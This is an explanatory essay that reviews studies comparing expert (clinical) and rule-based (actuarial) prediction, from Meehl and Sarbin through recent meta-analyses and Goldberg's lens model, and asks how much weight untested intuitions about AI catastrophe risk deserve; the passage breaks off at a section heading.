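# Clinical versus actuarial prediction and the trust owed to expert intuitions about AI risk

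## The two ways of predicting and the argument about AI risk

Psychologists have long asked whether an expert who weighs the evidence in their head can forecast how a person will turn out better than a fixed rule working from the same evidence. The expert's method is called clinical prediction, and the rule's is called actuarial prediction. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also practised psychotherapy, brought the question to the centre of his field with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Researchers have since run well over a hundred comparisons, and in most of them the rule did as well as the experts or better. Many experts objected that they saw things in a case that no formula contained and that they could not fully put into words. Some people now make a similar claim about the danger of advanced artificial intelligence, and the old comparisons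 bear on how far others should trust their judgment.

### Counselors, a clerk and first-year grades

In the fall of 1939, 162 freshmen, 73 men and 89 women, entered the arts college of the University of Minnesota, and the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared two ways of predicting how well they would do. In the first, a clerk put two numbers for each student into an equation, the percentile rank in high school and the score on a college aptitude test. In the second, five counselors made the predictions, four of them with doctorates and all with considerable experience of advising students. A counselor had the clerk's two numbers, an interviewer's notes, a vocational interest test, a personality inventory, further aptitude and achievement tests, and an eight-page form on which the student had described such things as siblings, hobbies and whether there was a quiet place to study at home.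 The counselor then interviewed the student and gave a prediction on an eight-point scale.

At the end of the quarter, Sarbin compared both sets of predictions with the students' honor-point ratios, a kind of grade average. Meehl's account of the study, copied out in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, gives the results as correlations, where 0 means the predictions are unrelated to the grades and 1 means they match perfectly. For the men, the counselors reached .35 and the clerk .45. For the women, the figures were .69 and .70. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in grades that the predictions account for, so among the men the equation accounted for about 20% and the counselors for about 12%. Meehl wrote in 1954 that the two methods did not differ significantly. Four decades later, he and William Grove, a colleague at Minnesota, called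 the difference for the men significant. With only 73 men, a gap of that size could easily be chance, so the earlier reading looks safer. On either reading, the counselors did not predict grades better than the clerk, despite their extra material.

High-school rank and the aptitude score are *cues*, the information a predictor uses. The honor-point ratio is the *criterion*, the later outcome against which Sarbin scored the predictions. The counselors were making *clinical predictions*, in which a person combines the information informally, in their head. Aegisdottir (2006) extends the term to "any judgment using informal or intuitive processes" to combine data about a client. Clinical prediction also happens outside clinics, as when a parole board discusses a prisoner's case and settles on a view.

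The clerk was making a *mechanical prediction*, one that applies a fixed, reproducible rule to recorded information. Any other clerk with the same two numbers would have got the same answer. Sarbin's equation was also *actuarial*, a narrower term, because its weights came from the outcomes of an earlier group of students. A rule can be mechanical without being actuarial. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted the outcome of parole by counting how many of 21 factors in a prisoner's record favored success or counted against it. According to Grove and Meehl, experts had decided which way each factor pointed. Psychologists often call both sorts of rule "actuarial" or "statistical". The difference matters for AI risk because anyone can write down a rule, but an actuarial rule has to be based on past outcomes.

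### Collecting information and combining it

Meehl split prediction into two jobs, collecting the information and combining it into a forecast. The dispute was about the second job, though it was often misunderstood as one between psychological tests and interviews. A psychologist can read test scores impressionistically, and a criminologist can turn life histories into a table, as Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck did for delinquency. A rule can also make use of human perception. In 1941, a researcher named Wittman built a scale to predict which schizophrenic patients would recover after electroshock treatment. One of its 30 items was a psychiatrist's view on whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. This judgment was highly interpretive, but once recorded it went into the scale like any other fact.

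In one study in Meehl's 1954 review, skilled readers of interview records could observe the important features of a case but could not combine them into a valid prediction. They rated several fairly complex features of each case, and a crude formula that combined their ratings correlated .62 with how far the client later progressed. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity and they did not agree with one another. This suggests that a trained observer's impressions can be useful as inputs to a rule.

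Some clinicians replied that the controversy was needless, since a sensible practitioner uses both methods. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) answers with an example about a dental school. An equation predicts that an applicant called Jones will do well, but the dean's committee, looking at the same file, predicts that he will do poorly. The school can use experience to improve the equation for next year, or statistics to educate the committee, but it must admit or reject Jones this year, so it has to follow one forecast. The only sensible question is which method tends to be right.

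### What makes a comparison fair

Such a question has an answer only if the test gives neither side a hidden advantage, and the conditions are stricter than they sound.

A fair comparison requires both methods to make predictions about the same people. Some studies let clinicians reserve judgment on doubtful cases, while the rule had to make a prediction for every case. Skipping the hard cases makes clinicians look more accurate, so Grove and Meehl excluded these comparisons unless they could treat the reserved judgments as a "maybe" and score them that way.

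The clinician and the rule must also work from the same information, or one must have all the information the other has. Grove and Meehl kept studies in which the clinician knew everything the rule used and more, as in Sarbin's, and found none in which the rule had the extra information. They reasoned that a bias of known direction does harm only when it could explain the result. If the better-informed clinician wins, either judgment or the extra information could be the reason, but the extra information can't explain a loss or a tie.

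Both methods have to be tested against the same outcome, and nobody's prediction should influence how that outcome is judged. In Wittman's study the psychiatrists gave their prognoses at a conference before treatment, and a meeting of the therapy staff decided afterwards how well each patient had done. The staff may well have remembered the prognoses. Grove and Meehl suspect that this inflated the psychiatrists' score, though the scale still predicted better.

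The last condition keeps the comparison fair to the clinicians. A statistician who fits an equation to a group of people chooses the weights that suit that group, including its chance features, so the equation's accuracy on those people overstates how well it works. Psychologists correct for this by testing the equation on new cases, which they call cross-validation. The interview formula had a correlation of .62 on the cases used to build it and .52 on 47 new ones. Meehl complained in 1954 that some of the studies he reviewed had skipped this step, though Sarbin had included it.

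### Judgments whose grounds stay unspoken

A *tacit judgment* is one whose holder cannot state its grounds well enough for others to apply them. The idea owes most to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His example was that a person can pick out a friend's face among thousands but usually cannot say how.

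People call judgments tacit in several different situations, which need different responses. Sometimes the grounds cannot be stated at all. Polanyi noted that the police had partly got around the difficulty of describing a face by letting a witness assemble a likeness from pictures of noses and mouths. But the witness still has to match the remembered nose to a printed one, and cannot say how. If a forecast rests on something like this, questioning the forecaster will not reveal the grounds, and an outsider can only ask how often such forecasts have come true.

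Often, though, the expert just hasn't stated the grounds yet, because nobody has asked or there has been no reason to spell them out. Grove and Meehl had a suggestion for clinics in this position that is easy to follow. They proposed tape-recording the case conferences, listing the facts that clinicians bring up when they argue for or against a decision, and building a rule from the list. The witness with the box of printed noses is partly in this situation too, since with the right tool he could convey a good deal that he could not have volunteered.

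Sometimes an expert explains everything and the audience still cannot follow. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi described a medical student listening to a radiologist explain the shadows on a chest X-ray. The radiologist names each feature aloud, but the student at first sees only ribs. After some weeks of looking and listening, the student begins to see the lungs. Calling the radiologist's judgment tacit is misleading, because he has explained his grounds to anyone willing to do the work of learning to see them. In practice, though, a newcomer in the first week has to take the expert's word for it, much as in the case of the face.

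### The argument

The dispute over AI risk is about whether AI systems more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of human control or human extinction, and how likely that is. Most of the dispute consists of stated arguments. But some people who are alarmed say their confidence also rests on intuitions they developed over years of working on the problem and cannot fully put into words. Some people who are not alarmed also rely on intuition, from years of building AI systems or of watching earlier scares come to nothing. Any principle for weighing these intuitions has to apply to both groups.

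The case against giving it much weight runs as follows.

1. Where researchers can score experts and rules on the same information, the rules match or beat the experts.
2. The experts in those comparisons sincerely reported insight that they could not state.
3. So a sincere report of such insight, from someone without a track record, is weak evidence of accuracy.
4. Tacit judgments about AI risk are reports of this kind.

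The evidence for the opening premise is strong, since only 8 of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl tallied favoured the clinician. In *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), Grove judged that Meehl's early conclusion had "stood up extremely well." Grove was Meehl's co-author, so he is hardly neutral, but the tally does not depend on his opinion.

The claim about sincere reports of insight has less support than its importance to the argument suggests. The tally measured accuracy and did not record what the clinicians felt they knew. The best evidence comes from Meehl himself. In an essay written soon after his book, he explained that theory and introspection on his own mental activity as a therapist had led him to credit the clinician with certain unique powers. He had this impression even though he had collected the statistics himself. His case shows that the impression of special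 insight can survive full knowledge of the evidence against it, but nobody seems to have measured how common it was among the clinicians who lost to the formulas.

The count would matter, because the step to weak evidence depends on it. Suppose a share *p* of experts really do have the skill, that a skilled expert reports insight with probability *a*, and that an unskilled one does so with probability *b*. Then the chance that an expert who reports insight has it is

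*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Grove and Meehl imagine a hundred clinicians of whom one or two beat the formula, and ask what would entitle a particular clinician to claim to be one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of experts have real skill, and that skilled experts report insight 90% of the time and unskilled ones 60%. A report of insight then raises the chance that an expert is skilled from 2% to about 3%. If unskilled experts made such reports only 9% of the time, the chance would rise to about 17%. The reports are weak evidence if people without the skill make them nearly as often as people with it. Grove and Meehl conclude that a clinician is not entitled to claim to be an exception "without collecting track record data." Meehl had already warned that the best clinician in a single study may be only the luckiest of several mediocre guessers, so the track record would also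 have to be long.

Defenders of intuition can fairly object that the studies compared experts with rules, and an expert can lose to a rule and still be quite accurate. The predictions of Sarbin's counselors correlated .69 with the women's grades. If one of these counselors reported an insight, her report was poor evidence that she could predict better than the clerk applying the rule, but good evidence that she was worth listening to when no clerk was available. The studies therefore support a narrower reading of the third premise, that such a report is weak evidence that the expert knows something *beyond* what the available cues already show.

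The argument depends most on its fourth premise. People describe their judgments about AI risk much as clinicians describe theirs, but researchers have tested only the clinicians' judgments, which did no better than a formula. The lack of a comparable test for strong feelings about AI could be a reason to expect the same result or a reason to doubt that the comparison applies. The premise is also false of anyone who has written down their reasons, even if those reasons are hard to follow.

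### Discounting and replacement

People draw two conclusions from this argument. The *discounting conclusion* is that an untested tacit judgment deserves little weight beyond the stated arguments that come with it. Someone who accepts it will consider an alarmed researcher's reasons carefully but give little or no extra weight to the researcher's unexplained certainty. They will give equally little weight to the certainty of an engineer who is sure the feared outcome won't happen but cannot say why. Discounting both does not determine how large the danger is. That depends on the stated arguments, which might support a high or a low estimate.

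The bolder *replacement conclusion* is that an explicit rule should be used in place of the tacit judgment. The philosophers Bishop and Trout state it about as strongly as anyone. They argue that in some high-stakes work, experts would do better to hand their caseload to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve" and accept the child's answer. They add that discovering the formula takes some expertise.

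The argument for replacing expert judgment with a formula is hard to apply to AI risk, because it requires a formula and evidence that the formula works on cases its makers had not seen. When a practitioner objects that no equation exists for the task, Grove and Meehl agree that "one cannot use something one does not have," but they regard this as a small obstacle for a clinic. The staff can borrow a formula from another hospital, since one that beats clinicians in several places will probably do so in a new one, and a clerk can record its hits and misses over a few hundred cases. For catastrophe from advanced AI, there is no tested formula to borrow, and there are not hundreds of cases on which to test a new one.

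Their remaining suggestion does not require data on past outcomes. Where a borrowed rule fails, they write, a clinic can build its own by pooling its experts' opinions through the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's. They expect the resulting rule to do at least as well as the experts do now. People who forecast AI risk could already build a rule this way. It would be mechanical but not actuarial, and until it could be checked against outcomes, confidence in its accuracy would depend on the judgment of the experts it was meant to replace.

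## What the comparisons of experts and rules found

### Parole from three Illinois prisons

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of is Burgess's 1928 study of men on parole in Illinois. Burgess counted 21 factors, all matters of record, such as the nature of the crime, the length of the sentence, the man's age, his father's nationality and the county that had indicted him, and weighted them equally. Meehl's book gave the number of men as 1,000, which he and Grove later corrected to 3,000, a thousand from each of three prisons.

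Prison psychiatrists also made predictions about the men. Meehl gave figures for two of them, though he and Grove later wrote of three. In the passages that Pollock copied from the book, the psychiatrists were slightly better than Burgess's count at predicting success but worse at predicting failure. The count was right in 76% of its predictions of success, and the two psychiatrists were right in 85% and 80% of theirs. For predictions of failure, the count was right 69% of the time and the psychiatrists 30% and 51%.

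The psychiatrists could call a case doubtful and make no prediction, while Burgess's count gave a prediction for every man. Burgess did not report how often they did this. Leaving out the hard cases could easily have produced their lead of four to nine points on the successes, but it can't explain why they did so badly on the failures, where it should also have helped them. Meehl thought it "quite safe to favor the statistical method." That is hard to dispute for the failures, but the figures for the successes don't settle which method was better.

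### Meehl's review of 1954

By 1954 Meehl could find between 16 and 20 comparisons, depending on how strictly he defined one. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinicians or better. The exception was a 1953 study by Hovey and Stauffacher, which Grove and Meehl later reclassified as a tie because its test statistics were too high.

The size of the gap varied greatly. It was very wide in Wittman's study of electroshock treatment, which covered 343 patients. Wittman's scale forecast the outcome correctly for about 81% of them, and the psychiatrists did so for about 45%. Among the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale was right for 90% and the psychiatrists for 52%. Among the 139 who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Wittman had set the weights by judgment from earlier research, not by fitting them to these patients, so overfitting cannot account for the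 difference.

Melton ran a larger version of Sarbin's study. Fourteen counselors interviewed 543 freshmen for 45 minutes to an hour each and predicted their first-year grades. They had the two numbers used in the equation, plus an English test, a checklist of personal problems and a four-page personal inventory. The equation's average error was significantly smaller than theirs. The counselors tended to predict higher grades than the students earned. Eleven of the fourteen were less accurate than the equation, and the other three were more accurate by margins that could be due to chance.

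The dean's office at Harvard did better against the equation. According to a letter to Meehl from Henry Chauncey of the Educational Testing Service, three members of the office each predicted the grades of 100 entering students in 1936. They used the two numbers in the equation, along with letters of recommendation, a list of the student's activities and a statement of his reasons for coming to Harvard. Their predictions and the equation's all had correlations in the .60s with the grades. The equation came second, but the sample was too small to show whether the best of the three deans was really better than it.

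Meehl thought Sarbin's earlier, sweeping generalization in favor of statistics was premature. He pointed out that all but one of the studies predicted success in some kind of training or schooling, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. He wanted further research to find out which method was better in which situations.

### One scale for 136 studies

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer reviewed 45 studies, more than earlier reviewers had, and sorted them by how the researchers had collected information and how they had combined it. Mechanical combination did better than clinical combination, whether the information came from tests or interviews. Clinicians contributed most when a formula combined their impressions, as with the readers of interview records in Meehl's book.

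Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) made the most cited count of these comparisons in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. They looked for every study published in English since the 1920s that compared human and mechanical predictions about health or human behavior, and found 136 studies containing 617 comparisons. The outcomes included medical diagnoses, success in training, violence, parole violations and bankruptcy of firms. The judges' experience of the task ranged from none to many years.

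Some studies reported accuracy as hit rates and others as correlations, so the reviewers converted both to a common scale. A hit rate *p* became arcsin √*p*, and a correlation *r* became ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)). On this scale, a clinician who is right 50% of the time gets 0.79 and a rule that is right 60% of the time gets 0.89, a difference of 0.1. Correlations of .50 and .57 also differ by about 0.1. The reviewers took the median difference within each study as its result. If the result was at least 0.1 in either direction, they declared a winner, and otherwise they called the study a tie.

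By this standard, 63 studies clearly favored the rule, 65 were about equal and 8 clearly favored the clinician. (Grove and Meehl's summary, written before the full report came out, gave these counts as 64, 64 and 8.) On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate than the clinicians.

Grove and Meehl admit that the threshold of 0.1 was somewhat arbitrary. It amounts to ten percentage points for a clinician who is right half the time and about seven for one who is right 80% of the time. A difference of that size matters when a clinic sees thousands of patients, but it is easy to exaggerate. An online article from Palo Alto University about assessing the risk of violence says the rules had "dramatically better accuracy" in about a third of the comparisons, though a rule that was right 60% of the time would have met the threshold against a clinician who was right 50% of the time.

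The reviewers also looked for conditions under which clinicians do better, and found almost none. Experience and years of professional training made little or no difference to how clinicians fared against the rule. They did relatively worse when the information included an interview. Among the rules, equations with fitted weights did best, and simple unweighted sums like Burgess's did somewhat less well.

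Grove and Meehl had hoped that the eight studies in which clinicians did better would reveal an area where human judgment excels, but the studies covered different subjects and kinds of professional and had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attributed these results to chance and to the extra information that clinicians usually had. This is plausible, though only a very strong pattern would show up in eight studies.

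One of their selection rules worked against the clinicians. They left out studies that reported only that the two methods did not differ significantly, because these gave no figures to convert. Most would have counted as ties, so the true proportion of ties is probably somewhat higher than the count suggests.

### Therapists, job applicants and students

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered only mental health practitioners. It collected 67 studies from 56 years of research, which gave 92 measures of the difference between clinicians and rules. The rules were somewhat more accurate overall. Their advantage was 13% in the most stringent group of studies, which gave 48 of the measures. For predictions of violence or other crime it was 17%, according to Palo Alto University's article.

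Employers and universities still prefer to have people weigh an applicant's file as a whole. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, measured how much accuracy this loses. They found 17 studies, with 25 samples of workers or students, in which experts and a formula predicted the same outcome from the same or nearly the same information. Where the information differed, the experts had more. The average correlations with the outcome were as follows.

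| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .31 | .16 |
| College grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic achievement | .47 | .46 |

The result for job performance is the most striking, since the experts knew the jobs and the organizations and often had more information about the applicants than the formula used. Kuncel and colleagues calculate that an employer who hires three applicants in ten could lose about a quarter of its correct hiring decisions by relying on the experts instead of the formula. Even the formula, with a correlation of .44, accounts for only about 19% of the variation in job performance, compared with about 8% for the experts.

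Before any correction, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was Robertson and Hall's 1964 study of 38 students, in which faculty ratings correlated .74 with later achievement and the formula correlated .54.

These reviews share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Sarbin's data on freshmen, for example, appear in Meehl's book and make up two of Kuncel's 25 samples.

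### Objections to the tally

Of the studies that Grove and colleagues counted, 63 favored the rule, 8 favored the clinician, and the rest, nearly half, were ties. The ties don't show that the two methods are about equally good, because if they were, the studies with a clear winner should have split about evenly. A fair coin would produce a split this lopsided in the rule's favor less than once in a hundred billion tries. This calculation assumes that the studies are independent and that researchers were not more likely to publish the rule's victories, but neither problem is probably large enough to explain the result.

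Grove and Meehl would also choose the rule when the two methods tie, because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once calculated that a case conference in the Veterans Administration cost the taxpayer at least 12 times as much as a clerk with a formula. But the rule can sometimes cost more. Grove and Meehl mention a commercial service that charged about $30 to interpret a personality test. Most clinicians could read the test in 10 to 40 minutes, which would cost between $5 and $20 at the $30 an hour that Grove and Meehl assume.

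A tie means that the expert's opinion was about as accurate as the rule's, and cost doesn't matter when deciding whom to believe. If the expert had more information, either the extra information added little or the expert lost the benefit through mistakes in combining it. A statistical method called the lens model can distinguish these possibilities.

Another objection is that some researchers tested rules on the same cases to which they had fitted them, which can greatly inflate a rule's accuracy in small samples. If a statistician fits an equation with *k* cues unrelated to the outcome to *n* people, the expected square of its correlation with the outcome is *k*/(*n* − 1). With six cues and 35 people, this gives a correlation of about .42 from chance alone. One of Kuncel's samples had 35 people and drew on six kinds of information, and its equation's predictions correlated .78 with job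 performance, compared with .35 for the assessors' predictions. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this inflation. Under their strictest correction, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, although the experts did not outperform it on either.

The problem cannot explain all the results. Of the studies with several cues in Meehl's review, only seven used efficiently fitted statistical weights, and the other eight used weights set by judgment or some other crude method. Burgess and Wittman fitted no weights. Sarbin and Melton took their equations from earlier groups of students.

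Meehl himself suggested that the experts who lost to the rules might not have been very good. He knew little about the skill of many of the clinicians in his review, and remarked that an "otherwise undescribed Bavarian physician" might not be a fair sample of psychiatric insight. Melton's counselors were still graduate students. Only five of the studies Meehl reviewed reported results for each clinician separately. Later evidence weakens the objection, because Grove and colleagues found that experienced experts came little or no closer to beating the rules. A few people may still be consistently better than the rules, and averages over all experts would hide them.

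The statistician Cosma Shalizi suggests that the tests of experts against rules may not have reflected the way clinicians normally work, though he says he can't decide between this and other explanations. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), an online notebook he has continued to update, contrasts the literature on experts and rules with research on "fast and frugal" heuristics. That research seems to show that people are often very good judges when they face familiar problems in their natural form. Shalizi would like to see a comparison on a representative sample of real cases. Several of the older studies come close to this. Burgess used all the parolees from a period of years, and Sarbin's counselors interviewed new students at their own university as part of their job.

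The objection about the choice of outcomes is harder to answer. Researchers can compare predictions only when the outcome arrives soon enough and is clear enough to score. Grades and parole violations qualify, but even they are imperfect measures. Equations based mainly on a prisoner's past record correlate only about .30 with parole violation, partly because the authorities record a small minority of the offenses people commit.

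The scored outcome may also differ from the one that matters for a decision. Grove and Meehl rightly point out that a clinician who wants to change a patient's behavior still has to predict which treatment will work. But predicting what will happen under present conditions differs from predicting what an intervention will do. Shalizi credits the legal scholar Sonja Starr with making this point about sentencing, where a formula that estimates someone's risk of reoffending does not show how a longer sentence would change that risk.

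By 2000 the range of outcomes studied was much wider than the three kinds Meehl had listed, but every study in the tally used an outcome that someone could score. The tally therefore can't show how experts compare with rules on questions that nobody has been able to score, such as the probability of a catastrophe from AI.

### Comparisons since 2015

Much of this evidence is old. Fourteen of the 25 samples that Kuncel and colleagues used date from before 1980, and none is later than 2003. In 2021, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the existing reviews on predicting criminal behavior and found the same problem. Two thirds of the underlying studies came from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws in method. None of the reviews had directly compared risk assessment tools, which are standard scoring schemes for offenders, with unstructured judgment. Many studies had not asked a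 professional for a prediction and had used legal or administrative decisions as a stand-in. A decision to keep someone in prison might count as a prediction that the person would reoffend, even if the officials had other reasons for it.

Viljoen's group then made the missing direct comparison in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025), a meta-analysis of 31 studies with 45,673 risk judgments, using a plan registered in advance. Total scores on the tools predicted violent offending, sexual offending and offending of any kind significantly better than unstructured judgments did. The advantage held after the researchers accounted for weaknesses in the studies, and across different populations, settings and ways of measuring the outcome. In this field, at least, the earlier finding in favour of rules was not a product of old or careless studies.

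Doctors have done much better against rules. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination compared to prognostic clinical prediction models*, reviewed 41 studies in which doctors and statistical models predicted how patients would fare. They compared discrimination, the ability to tell patients who will have an outcome from those who won't. It is usually measured as the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome received a higher risk estimate than one who does not, so .5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The median was .73 for the models and .71 for the doctors. Of 124 comparisons, 58 showed no significant difference, 31 favored the models and 35 favored the doctors.

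This is the most important recent evidence on the doctors' side. It conflicts with the claim in Shalizi's notebook that there are "no known cases where clinicians reliably out-perform actuarial methods," unless the word "reliably" excludes most of the 35. The figures are not directly comparable with Grove's tally, because in their 2024 review Colunga-Lozano and colleagues counted individual comparisons, several of which could come from one study, and defined a win by statistical significance, not by the size of the gap. They also judged 39 of the 41 studies to be at high risk of bias. Their review gives good reason to doubt that rules win everywhere, but it is weak evidence that doctors are better.

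The models did have an advantage in *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a doctor is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk of dying will die. Only four studies compared doctors and models on calibration, and the models did better. A doctor might rank patients correctly by risk but still give them all probabilities that are too high. In a dispute about AI risk, people give probabilities for a single event, so ranking skill is of little use without calibration.

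In diagnosis, some of the difference between doctors and rules comes from how willing each is to call a patient ill. Suppose a doctor sends home only patients who are clearly well, while a rule sends home anyone with a low score. The doctor will miss fewer illnesses but alarm more healthy people, even if both are equally good at telling the sick from the well. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) attributes the differences it found mainly to such differences in threshold. The better method for a given illness then depends on how much harm a missed diagnosis does compared with a false alarm, which a count of hits does not measure.

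### The feeling of understanding

In a 2002 paper, *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, Bishop and Trout argued that the success of simple rules should change how philosophers think about understanding, explanation and good reasoning. Experts who have studied a case often feel that they grasp it and see how the facts fit together. Bishop and Trout think this feeling is no sign that an expert's prediction is right, because the experts who predicted less accurately than the formulas could have it too.

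Talking with someone for an hour can give a strong impression of understanding them. Melton's counselors had such conversations, yet most of them predicted less accurately than an equation that used two numbers. Across all 136 studies, clinicians did worse relative to rules when they had interview material. The studies differed in other ways, so interviews may not be the cause, but this is what we would expect if interviews added more confidence than accuracy.

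The results do not support the broad claim that a feeling of understanding is never worth anything. Doctors matched the models at telling patients apart, and the faculty in Robertson and Hall's study did much better than the formula. Expert understanding also went into some of the rules. Burgess relied on experts to say which facts about a prisoner mattered, and Wittman's scale included psychiatrists' impressions.

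In a direct test, experts would say which of their predictions they feel sure about, and researchers would check whether those come true more often. Burgess's study was a rough version of this, because his psychiatrists could set aside doubtful cases and make only the predictions they felt able to commit to. Their predictions of success were good, and slightly better than the count's. But of the men one psychiatrist expected to fail, seven in ten succeeded, as did about half of those the other expected to fail.

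## How much unstated skill adds, measured with the lens model

Counting wins shows how often experts lose to rules, but not why. An expert might weigh the cues wrongly or inconsistently, or the outcome might be hard for anyone to predict from those cues. Any of these problems might make an expert lose to a formula despite seeing patterns that it misses. The lens model gives a number for each of these factors, including the skill that a simple formula cannot express.

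### The equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured a judge as seeing an outcome only through a set of cues, much as through a lens. The cues are related on one side to the outcome and on the other to the judge's prediction. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, explain the idea with a study by Hillel Einhorn, in which pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from patients' biopsy slides. The cues were features of the slides, and the outcome was the number of months the patient lived.

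Researchers fit two formulas to the same cues. Each is a weighted sum, which multiplies every cue by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the first formula matches the outcomes, and the second the judge's predictions, as closely as possible. The second formula is called the *model of the judge*. It describes how this pathologist tends to weigh the features of a slide and contains no information about how the patients fared.

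Five correlations describe the result.

- *r*ₐ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the predictions and the outcomes.
- *R*ₑ is the predictability of the outcome, the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum fitted to them.
- *R*ₛ is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the predictions and the weighted sum fitted to them.
- *G* is the match between the two weighted sums. It equals 1 when the judge's weights rank and space the cases exactly as the best weights do.
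- *C* is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained.

Ledyard Tucker showed in 1964 how they fit together:

*r*ₐ = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

The equation follows from splitting the outcome and the prediction each into a weighted sum of the cues and a remainder. Regression, the method that finds the weights, leaves remainders that are uncorrelated with every cue, and therefore with both weighted sums. The outcome and the prediction can then correlate only through their sums and through their remainders. If the outcome and the prediction each have a standard deviation of 1, the sums have standard deviations of *R*ₑ and *R*ₛ, and the remainders' are the two square roots in the equation. Multiplying the two sums' standard deviations together and by their correlation, doing the same for the remainders, and adding the two products gives the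 equation.

Skill beyond a weighted sum would appear in *C*. For example, a pathologist might know that two features of a slide are far worse together than the sum of their separate effects, which a weighted sum cannot express. For patients with both features, the pathologist's judgment will be more pessimistic than the model of the judge predicts, and those patients will also die sooner than the formula for survival predicts. The two remainders rise and fall together, so *C* is positive.

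For a judge with *R*ₑ = *R*ₛ = 0.8, *G* = 0.9 and *C* = 0.1, the first part of the equation gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576. Each square root is 0.6, so the second part gives 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, and the judge's accuracy is 0.61. A model of the judge applies the judge's weights without variation, so its accuracy is *G* · *R*ₑ = 0.72. Replacing the judge with the model loses the 0.036 that came from reading patterns but gains 0.144 from consistency. The judge would need a *C* above 0.4 to be more accurate than the model.

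In general, the model of the judge wins when

*G* · *R*ₑ · (1 − *R*ₛ) > *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

The left side is the accuracy the judge loses through inconsistency, and the right side is the accuracy gained from unmodelled skill. If a weighted sum predicts the outcome perfectly, the right side is zero, and any judge with some valid knowledge and less than perfect consistency does worse than the model. The judge needs much less unmodelled skill when the outcome is hard to predict. With *G* and *R*ₛ as before but *R*ₑ at 0.4, a *C* of about 0.13 is enough for the judge to match the model.

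### Twenty-nine clinicians and their own formulas

Goldberg (1970) worked out this condition in *Man versus Model of Man* and tested it on data that Meehl had collected. The data covered 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics, about half psychotic and the rest neurotic. Each had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that gives scores on a number of scales, and 29 clinical psychologists used 11 of those scores to rate every patient from least to most psychotic. The criterion was the diagnosis made by the patient's own hospital or clinic. Meehl had chosen this problem because practitioners believed that clinicians had to read the scores in combination and that adding them up would be a poor substitute, so it should have suited people who read patterns.

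Goldberg modeled each psychologist by fitting a weighted sum of the 11 scores to that psychologist's own ratings. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated .31. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model was more accurate than the psychologist. The gain was small, but the models were fitted without using the diagnoses, so it came entirely from what they left out of the psychologists' judgments.

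The typical psychologist had a *G* of .68, an *R*ₛ of .77 and a *C* of .08, and the *R*ₑ for the task was .46. With these values in the equation, the weighted sum contributes about .24 to accuracy and the unmodelled skill about .05. Perfect consistency would have raised the weighted sum's contribution by about .07. The psychologists were therefore detecting something real that a weighted sum of the scores missed, and it made up about a sixth of their accuracy. But they needed a *C* of about .13 to match the accuracy of their own models.

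Goldberg also built each model from only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, and it still did better than the psychologist in 72% of comparisons.

The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated .35 with the diagnoses, higher than all but a few of the individuals, but a model fitted to that average reached only .33. Averaging cancels out much of the random error in individual ratings, so the model had little left to correct. *R*ₛ rose to .89. *C* also rose, to .13, which suggests that some of the pattern reading was common to many of the psychologists. The model lost this shared pattern reading, and that loss outweighed the gain from removing the remaining error.

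The typical psychologist also beat the typical model in two of the seven samples, though in one by only .01. The other sample had 181 patients, whose clinic had diagnosed them without seeing the test results. There the typical psychologist scored .20, the typical model scored .13, and *C* was .19. In the smallest sample, with 42 patients, *C* was −.16 and the model led by .10. Samples that small give unstable values, but the one with 181 patients is large enough to cast doubt on treating the overall figure of .08 as fixed.

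Goldberg proposed the method for settings where nobody has outcome data, such as a suicide prevention centre whose staff rarely learn what became of their callers. AI risk also lacks outcome data, but the accuracy of a model of the judge is *G* · *R*ₑ, and without outcomes nobody knows whether *G* is high, zero or negative. Goldberg quotes a warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that a simulation of judges will reproduce any misconceptions they share. The method also requires dozens of judgments about separate cases described by the same cues, which a researcher with one view about one future has not made.

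### Averages over many tasks

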